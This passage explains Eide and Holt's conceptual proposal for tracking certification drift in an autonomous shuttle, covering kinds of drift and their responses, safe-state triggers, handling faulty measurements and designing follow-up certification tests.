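This is the distance to the nearest certified state, and it is zero while the system stays inside the region. Eide and Holt distinguish four kinds of drift:

| What drifts | Example for the shuttle | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Somebody installs an unapproved version of the detector | Restrict, re-evaluate or suspend the shuttle |
| Its measured abilities | The detector recognises fewer people at dusk | The same |
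| Its operation | Emergency stops become more frequent | The same |
| The environment | Electric scooters become common | Certify again, or redefine the operational design domain |

A change in the environment gets its own response because the shuttle may be working exactly as before, while its certificate describes road conditions that have since changed. This distinction is useful, but new certification takes time and scooter riders are at risk in the meantime, so the operator should also slow the shuttles down until the certification is complete.

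Sudden dangers bypass the distance altogether. A collision or an abrupt exit from the approved area triggers an immediate transition to a safe state.

Eide and Holt concede that nobody can observe Δ(t) as a single number. Operators would instead have to monitor substitutes, such as sensor statistics and task results, which have no common unit. The proposal is conceptual, and only a trial on a real fleet could show how many alarms it would produce.

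If a cautious authority limits a system according to the worst result it has ever recorded, a single faulty measurement would restrict the system permanently. If 1% of weekly measurements are faulty, the chance of at least one faulty measurement is 41% in the first year and 93% within five years. To avoid this, Eide and Holt would quarantine an isolated bad result until a second measurement confirms it or a check rules out a measurement error.

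Once a failure is confirmed, the next certification test must include the situation in which it occurred. For the shuttle, this might be encountering a person in a reflective coat at dusk. The developers will know about this situation and train the system for it, so the testers should use different coats and places from those in the original incident.
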